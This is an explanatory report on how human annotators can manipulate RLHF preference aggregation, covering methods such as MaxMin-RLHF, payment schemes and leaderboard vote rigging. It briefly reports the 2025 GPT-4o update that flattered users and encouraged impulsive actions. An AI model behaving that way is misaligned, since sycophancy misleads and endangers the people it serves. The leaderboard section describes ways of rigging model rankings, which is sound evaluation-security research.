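The developer gives each of $k$ annotators a fixed set of $n$ comparisons and collects all the answers before training. Honest annotators answer with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their true weights. Strategic annotators choose false weights and answer as if those were true, hoping for a policy that gets a higher reward under their true weights. The developer wants to maximize the average reward across annotators.

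One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates everyone's weights and chooses the policy with the highest total reward under cautious estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single annotator can ruin the result. This version of their example has eleven annotators, one of them a nurse, and $B=10$.

| | Accuracy | Nursing detail | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
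| Response b | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Weights of the other ten (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurse's true weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The nurse's reported weights | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If everyone is honest, *a* has a total reward of 9.9 and *b* only 0.1, so the developer trains the model to give *a*. Nobody cares about bullet points, but if the nurse answers as if only they mattered, *b* appears to be worth 9.95 and the method switches to *b*. The true total falls by 99%, while the nurse gains 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that other numbers can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

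The nurse can easily lie by always picking the response with more bullet points. The lie works because the nurse's reported weight can be as large as the other ten annotators' weights combined. If those ten all cared about accuracy with a weight of 10, their total would be about 99 and the lie would fail. So the damage depends heavily on how far the limit on reported weights exceeds the annotators' true weights.

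### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method reaches at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. This limit is a third with three annotators and 1% with 100.

The proof treats RLHF as an election. Every response gets its own feature, so annotators can value the responses in any way. Each annotator values their favorite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that can produce at least three different responses must always follow one annotator, the dictator. If the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite, that response is worth almost $k$ in total, but the method produces the dictator's favorite, which is worth about 1. A method that can produce only two responses does even worse when every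 annotator values both at almost 0.

This argument is sound for methods that always settle on one response. Language models usually choose at random among several responses, and the extension to random policies seems to have a gap. The extension relies on a 1978 theorem of Gibbard's about voting rules that are strategyproof for every set of values that fits a voter's ranking, but the constructed election is strategyproof only for the particular values just described. A method that also uses reported strengths might not be covered by the theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has yet characterized all the strategyproof methods of this kind.

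If no reward is negative, the developer can guarantee an expected total of at least $1/k$ of the best total by picking an annotator at random and giving that annotator's favorite response. Each annotator then has at least a $1/k$ chance of their best result, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the sum of everyone's best results, and no single response can exceed that sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if responses can also harm people, this method can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total.

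### Taking the median of the weights

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and propose a method called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes an annotator's answers most probable. The developer computes an MLE for each annotator, with a range of plausible values around it, then takes the median weight across annotators for each feature. Because the true weights could lie anywhere in these ranges, many medians are possible. The developer chooses the policy whose worst result over all of them is best.

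In the bullet-point example, ten of the eleven annotators give bullet points a weight of 0, so the median is 0 whatever the nurse claims.

The main assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature to its upper limit if its median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. In effect, the annotators vote on each feature separately by majority rule. If the developer could observe the reported weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof, for much the same reason that majority rule over separate rounds is.

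Real features often conflict, and annotators can then gain by exaggerating again. Suppose three annotators weight accuracy and brevity at (1, 0.4), (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.6). Only two responses are possible, one with 0.5 of each feature and one with 0.75 accuracy and no brevity. With the median weights of 1 and 0.6, the first response scores 0.8 and the second 0.75, so the first is chosen. The first annotator prefers the second response and can get it by claiming a weight of 2 on accuracy. The median weights are then 2 and 0.6, and the second response scores 1.5 against 1.3 for the first.

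Even when the main assumption holds, the guarantee is only approximate, because estimation errors can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that annotator $i$ can gain by lying is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if annotator $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some features that a policy could change. They have to be informative about every possible policy, since a lie could lead the developer to any of them. Annotators can't influence $\kappa_i$, because the developer chooses the comparisons. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons from each annotator.

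At most, an annotator might benefit from exaggerating weights without changing their signs. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since it only makes the developer less likely to get a sign wrong.

They also claim that the method approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. One term in their bound is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, so if the developer doubles the panel, each member must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term from growing.

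The claim also requires the median weight to approach the average as the panel grows, which isn't true in general. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly dislike long answers, with a weight of −1, while 40% badly need them, with a weight of 3. The average weight is 0.6, so long answers maximize welfare, but the median is −1 and the method makes answers short. Adding annotators doesn't help if opinion stays divided this way. The claim holds if opinions are spread symmetrically around their average.

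Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so their results don't show how much a real annotator could gain or how many comparisons the median method would need in practice.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume linear rewards, but they set aside how to estimate them. In their model, the deployed system faces many questions with two responses each. The developer can settle each question by a vote that counts only which response each person prefers, and this is strategyproof. Choosing one person at random for each question is a special case. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply a dictatorship here, because each question has only two options and the decision on one doesn't restrict the others. Voting can still reduce welfare, since a majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with a great deal at stake.

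They also show that ordinary RLHF is closer to such a vote than it looks. If the training questions resemble those the model will face, a model trained on pooled comparisons gives everyone exactly the same welfare as one that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen annotator's answer.

An annotator therefore does best by always picking the response they prefer, even if only slightly. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is an exaggeration, since an honest annotator with a slight preference would often pick the other response. If everyone exaggerates, the developer learns nothing about how strongly people feel, and the result is a strategyproof vote. The nurse would gain nothing from the bullet-point lie, because picking a response she likes less would only make the model more likely to give it. The lie helped her earlier because the developer added up the estimated preference strengths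 and always gave the response with the highest total.

The worst cases may also be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their mechanisms on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, and on 2,387 annotators' choices between chatbot responses. Choosing a person at random lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in each dataset, because minorities with strong preferences seldom faced majorities with weak ones. On the chatbot data, however, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The tests used preferences that people had already expressed, so they don't show how annotators behave when they know how the developer will use their answers.

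### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-off cluster

The methods so far aim for high total welfare or follow majorities. Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose to protect minorities with a max-min rule. They first sort annotators into clusters with similar preferences. The algorithm alternates between assigning each annotator to the cluster whose reward model best predicts their answers and refitting each reward model to its members' answers. The developer then looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

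$$\max_\pi \left[\min_u \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],$$

where $r_u(x,y)$ is cluster $u$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The last term is the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its size. At each step of training, the developer finds the cluster with the lowest average score and adjusts the policy in its favor.

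In tests of MaxMin-RLHF, GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences. When one cluster of annotators outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When policies were trained on a different pair of clusters at the same ratio, the larger cluster preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 56% of the time, and the smaller cluster preferred them 45% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF raised these figures to 58% and 56%. *MPO* (2025) lists practical drawbacks of the method, including unstable training and the computation needed to fit several reward models.

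This is a max-min rule over clusters, not leximin. If one policy gives three clusters average scores of 1, 2 and 2 and another gives them 1, 5 and 5, leximin chooses the second. Under the objective above, the two differ only in the penalty, so the policy closer to the fine-tuned model scores higher. The objective also doesn't number the clusters, so it isn't the priority max-min rule in the 2024 theorem. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a third way to break ties, which is to choose the policy with the highest total welfare among those that maximize the lowest welfare.

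The objective also has a problem of scale, because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to all of one cluster's scores would leave every predicted comparison unchanged but could change which cluster looks worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features, which fixes the zero point.

They use an example with two annotators, each treated as a cluster, and two responses to show that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof. They ignore the penalty and assume enough data to estimate the reported weights exactly. The table gives both annotators' true rewards and the rewards the first would appear to get under two different lies.

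| Response | Annotator 1, true | Annotator 2 | Annotator 1, lie A | Annotator 1, lie B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

If both are honest, the method gives a, because b would leave annotator 2 with only 3/8. In lie A, which Kleine Buening and colleagues use, annotator 1 claims that a is worthless. If the policy may mix responses, the method then gives b 4/7 of the time, rather than switching to b completely as they conclude. Annotator 1 now appears to do better than annotator 2 under b, so this mix maximizes the lowest score. Annotator 1's true average reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.64.

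Lie B, which isn't in the paper, does better. If annotator 1 also understates how good b is, the method has to give b every time to raise annotator 1's apparent reward to 3/8, and annotator 1's true reward is 0.75. The nurses gained from the same trick in the bug-fix example by hiding a success.

### An obvious lie under MaxMin-RLHF

No published work seems to apply NOM to preference learning. The two-response example contains an obvious manipulation, so this simple version of MaxMin-RLHF does not satisfy NOM.

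In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, responses a and b have the features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0). If annotator 1 is honest, annotator 2's answers may lead the method to give a every time, so annotator 1's worst-case reward is 0.5. Suppose annotator 1 instead reports weights that give a the lowest score the limit on weights allows, about $-0.71B$, and give b about $-0.53B$. If the model always gave a, annotator 1 would appear worse off than annotator 2, and giving b some of the time would raise the lowest score. The exception is when annotator 2 reports exactly the same weights, in which case both appear to prefer b and the model gives it every time.

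Whatever annotator 2 reports, the model gives b at least a fifth of the time. The lie therefore raises annotator 1's worst case from 0.5 to about 0.55, and annotator 1 can tell it without knowing annotator 2's answers. The lie resembles the blank ballot because annotator 1 claims to be unhappy with everything.

The effect depends on the zero point of the scores. If the developer shifted each annotator's scores so that the two responses averaged zero, two annotators who disagreed would get each response half the time, however strong a preference each reported. This fix plays a similar role to a ban on blank ballots, but the argument covers only two annotators and two responses.

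*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) comes closest in this literature to a weaker standard. It limits how much a group can gain by manipulation according to the group's share of the population. Unlike NOM, it limits the size of the gain, whether or not the group could recognize it.

### Rewarding accuracy over time

Another approach is to give annotators a reason to be honest. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose changing each annotator's influence over time. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extend the idea to apps whose users report things like traffic conditions. Each worker states how probable it is that one of two responses is correct, and the platform averages the reports using the workers' current weights. Once it learns the truth, for example from road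 sensors, it updates worker $i$'s weight to

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,(1-\alpha\, e_i^t),$$

where $e_i^t$ is the worker's average squared error in round $t$ and $\alpha$ is a small constant.

Under squared error, workers minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. A worker who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.28 from reporting 0.8 and 0.40 from reporting 1. Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. If the platform gave a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5 and 0 to the rest, the same worker would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

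Hao and Duan prove that over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. The average excess per round shrinks slowly to zero as $T$ grows. With 50 workers and weekly rounds for a year, the bound allows an average excess of 0.58, although a platform that always reported 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25 per round. If the platform instead takes the median of the reports, the average excess may never shrink, because the most accurate worker may be far from the median.

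The method can't settle disagreements about what a model should be like, because nothing can show whether nurses are right to want more cautious answers in the way that sensors can show whether a road was congested. Hao and Duan also assume that workers want influence or payment for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people usually care about the policy that results. An association that wants one particular update might accept less future weight to get it.

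Under Hao and Duan's rule, a worker gains relative weight only by being right, which requires the developer to know afterwards what was right. Sequential leximin creates nearly the opposite incentive, because a group gains weight by appearing to lose.

### Paying for honest answers

Payments can work without a ground truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two types. The first follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, under which participants pay for the harm their reports cause to others. In the bullet-point example, the nurse's lie harms the other ten annotators by a total of 9.9, so the nurse would pay 9.9 to gain 0.1 and would do better to be honest.

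Payment mechanisms deal directly with exaggeration, but they require the developer to express everyone's rewards in money and to charge people for giving feedback. They also give more influence to people who can pay more. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical. Hao and Duan add that most such mechanisms cover a single round of feedback, whereas repeated rounds give people more opportunities to act strategically.

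The second type pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. Under the Bayesian truth serum, for example, annotators give an answer and predict how common each answer will be. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted, so even annotators with a minority opinion can earn well. This suits annotators who work for the money and have little interest in the model. It offers less protection against a stakeholder who cares about the outcome, because the payment for honesty would have to exceed what the stakeholder could gain by steering the model.

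## How far feedback on deployed models meets the assumptions

No AI developer has said publicly that it chooses updates by a max-min or leximin rule, and no documented way of collecting feedback on deployed models works like either rule. One can therefore only compare the theorem's assumptions with procedures that developers designed for other purposes.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, comes closest to letting users vote on updates. Its post *Faster V7, ideas ranking party, and better moderation* describes a ranking in which each user sees five ideas for new features and divides 25 points among them. Users can do this as often as they like, and a public leaderboard shows how the ideas rank. The company was collecting ideas for another vote in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Collecting ideas to improve Midjourney* (2026).

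OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's public consultation, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes.

OpenAI also gets everyday feedback from ChatGPT users, who can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tries a new version on a small number of users before launching it.

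| Assumption | ChatGPT ratings and trials | OpenAI's consultation | Midjourney's idea votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballots | No, rating is optional | Full ranking for each prompt, but some people saw more prompts than others | Only five ideas at a time |
| Yes-or-no approval | Thumbs, but for single answers | No, rankings | No, points |
| Known number of rounds | No | Single consultation | No |
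| Stable identities | No sign of a fixed panel | Panel recruited for one study | No, users come and go and may vote repeatedly |
| Hidden tallies | Yes | OpenAI released the data at the end | No, public leaderboard |
| Candidates independent of the votes | No, ratings help train them | Responses yes, proposed changes no | Mostly, since Midjourney compiles the list first |
| Binding rule | No | No | No |

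### Thumbs, rankings and points

A thumbs-up expresses approval of one answer rather than of an update. Most of the feedback a ballot would collect is also missing. A user who never clicks has in effect left every ballot blank, and a developer using a max-min rule would have to decide whether that user is content or has given up.

Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* has a similar gap. Users pick the more beautiful of two images or press "skip" if they aren't sure. A skip seems to mean indifference, so a max-min rule should probably count it as approval of both images. But a user who finds both images ugly has no other button to press, except one for reporting offensive content.

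Giving each user 25 points puts all users on the same scale, which avoids one problem with numerical scores. It also creates a reason to misreport, even if the leaderboard only adds up the points. Suppose Midjourney plans to build the top two ideas, and a user thinks a better editor deserves 15 points and faster video 10. If the leaderboard shows the editor far ahead and faster video just behind a rival for second place, she does best to give all 25 points to faster video. This is much like free-riding, although the rule gives no priority to the worst-off. The fixed budget links the ideas, just as a max-min rule links the rounds.

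Midjourney tells users that voting repeatedly helps. If every vote counts, a user can give out 500 points by voting twenty times, rather than 25 by voting once, without creating false accounts.

Participants in OpenAI's consultation had much less information they could use to manipulate the result. To change the Model Spec by misreporting, they would have had to predict what proposals a researcher or an AI model would draw from about 1,000 people's rankings, and which of those proposals would pass an internal review. This difficulty probably protects against lying better than NOM does, but only because each participant had so little control over the result.

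### No fixed series and no fixed electorate

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and then released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it presents as a response to user feedback on tone and relevance. Nobody could have voted on all these updates in advance, so a developer in OpenAI's position could use only a round-by-round rule such as sequential leximin.

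Sequential leximin requires a record of who lost last time. OpenAI says its trials involve a small number of users, but doesn't mention following the same people from one update to the next. Its consultation doesn't provide a lasting panel either. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, but not a group that votes repeatedly.

Without stable identities, a developer can't compensate anyone for past losses. But a user who takes part in only one trial has no future priority to protect, so she has no reason to free-ride.

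### When the votes shape the candidates

The theorem takes the list of candidates in each round as given. In practice, feedback often helps create the next candidate. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* described a plan to collect image ratings for one day to improve how the company's next model rendered text. It also warned users that the images did not represent the model Midjourney was about to release.

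Even majority rule can be manipulable when votes in one round affect which updates are built for the next. Suppose nurses, teachers and programmers vote on updates a and c. All three groups accept a, and the programmers also accept c. The developer will build an improved version of c for round two only if at least two groups approve the original. The nurses dislike c but would like the improved version, as would the programmers. If the nurses falsely approve c, a still wins round one, and the improved c wins round two with two votes out of three. If the nurses are honest, the improved c is never built, and they may like nothing else in round two.

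The proof of the 2024 theorem swaps the other groups' approvals for two candidates in one round and relies on everything else staying the same. If the ballots in that round also determine later candidates, the swap may change those candidates too, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

### When honest feedback misleads

Feedback can be a bad basis for choosing an update for three reasons. People may misreport to get an update they want, they may honestly approve of an update that turns out to be harmful, or an outsider may corrupt the vote. NOM addresses only misreporting. OpenAI's and Midjourney's accounts contain no example of misreporting, but it could have gone unnoticed because a dishonest thumbs-up looks the same as an honest one.

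The best-documented failure is of the second kind. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Groups that vote on improvements separately may therefore approve every part of an update and still dislike the whole.

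Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

None of this required anyone to lie. A strategyproof vote among the trial users would presumably have approved the same update, and so would leximin, which in a single round with equal records picks the candidate that the most groups approve.

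Giving the expert testers a separate ballot wouldn't have solved the problem either. Suppose the trial users count as one group that approves only the new version, and the testers as another that approves only the current one. A max-min rule can satisfy only one group, so the tie-break decides. Over a long series of such disputes, each group would get its way half the time, so half the updates the testers distrusted would ship.

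OpenAI committed to treating concerns such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block an update, even when user trials look good.

 

User feedback doesn't bind the developer, which makes NOM nearly meaningless. If OpenAI may ship any candidate regardless of what users report, every report has the same best case and the same worst case, so no lie can improve either. A developer that ignored its users entirely would satisfy NOM for the same reason.

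### Campaigns to keep old models

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It withdrew the model again on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from GPT-4o users had already shaped the personality and customization options of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

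A simple count of successes is a poor measure when updates can be reversed. The model in the theorem gives a group full credit for every update it approves, however soon the developer withdraws it. The people who wanted GPT-4o won in August but lost six months later, and some of what they got in exchange disappeared within another month.

The outcome depends heavily on who gets a ballot, as in the example with 100 groups. With one vote per user, the 0.1% would almost never decide the outcome under majority rule. If the campaign to keep GPT-4o instead voted as one of ten stakeholder groups, a max-min rule would protect it as much as any other group.

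Campaigners have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI says that the subscribers who got GPT-4o back had asked for more time to move their work to newer models. A newer petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks OpenAI to keep an older voice feature permanently instead of retiring it on December 11, 2026. Someone who would be content with another year might still sign it.

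Actions that take effort are better evidence of what people want. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own replacements. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without the training data or methods. Others could then run the model, and OpenAI wouldn't have to.

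Both campaigns want the old and the new to coexist, but the voting model assumes that exactly one candidate wins for everybody. Where coexistence is possible, it is better than a vote. A user who picks a friendlier tone in ChatGPT's settings changes only her own chatbot, so she gains nothing by misreporting. Developers that release weights can also serve different groups one after another. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* describes that model as the size its community had requested most. The company released it after a model of another size, without replacing the earlier one.

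Some choices remain collective, though. Most people presumably keep the default settings, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that no single default can suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

### Attacks on public leaderboards

On public leaderboards such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to combine their votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so a company might want to corrupt the vote even if it has no interest in what users prefer.

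In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. They found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank, and in one demonstration a model rose 15 places. An attacker who rigged only the comparisons that included the favored model might need more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place. Rigging the other comparisons works better because each model's score also depends on how its rivals do against other models.

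*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Gaining two or three places took under 2% of the votes, and attacks of up to 10,000 votes moved some models 20 places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so a bigger leaderboard is only somewhat safer. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, which may partly explain why estimates of the votes needed vary so much.

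Neither group attacked a live leaderboard. Their results show what would happen if the rigged votes were counted, and sites already use measures such as bot detection to stop them.

NOM doesn't cover these attacks, because they rely on one person casting many ballots. As with identity splitting, the natural defenses are verified accounts and limits on voting.

One of the attacks that Fleisig and colleagues tested works without false votes. A model's supporters can ask only the kinds of questions it handles well, then vote honestly for the better answer. In the tests, this raised some models by 15 places. The same could happen if a developer let groups choose the prompts for testing an update. The nurses might submit only questions where caution matters and rate every answer sincerely. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into categories and weighting each category equally, but someone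 has to choose the categories.

Rankings can be fragile even when no one attacks them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top. It also cites a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. A developer that ships whichever candidate is narrowly ahead may therefore be basing the choice on a few careless votes.

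### Who writes the list

Fleisig and colleagues also found that someone could raise a model's rank by adding other models to the leaderboard. If a third model usually loses to the favored model but beats that model's rivals, adding copies of it lowers the rivals' ranks. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. A different weighting of the votes cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

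Leximin and the priority max-min rule resist this trick, because an extra candidate changes a group's successes only if the candidate wins a round. This assumes that groups don't become choosier when the list gets longer.

No voting rule can protect against leaving candidates out, because a rule can choose only from the list it is given. In the earlier example with 100 groups and four rounds, 66 groups want a, 33 want b and one wants c. If the developer drops c from every ballot but still requires complete ballots, the last group has to approve something, so it names a. Leximin selects a twice and b twice, and the developer records two successes for each of the 100 groups, although the last group actually has none.

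The 2024 theorem still holds here because it applies to any list of candidates, including one the developer has drawn up to get the result it wants. On this list, the last group gets nothing whether it lies or not.

Developers have this control in all the documented cases. Midjourney (2024) combined users' ideas with its own before putting them to a vote, and Midjourney's *Share your ideas!* (2025) said only that users' suggestions "may be included". OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses for its consultation. It focused on preferences participants shared, but a max-min rule matters most when participants disagree. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without checking the final wording with the participants.

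A developer could give up some of this control by letting each group nominate one candidate per round. Approval ballots suit this better than leaderboard votes, since adding a losing nominee doesn't change the result. But the developer would have to build and test every nominee, and it would still need the power to reject harmful ones. An outside body could review those rejections to stop the developer from using safety as an excuse to remove an update it merely disliked.
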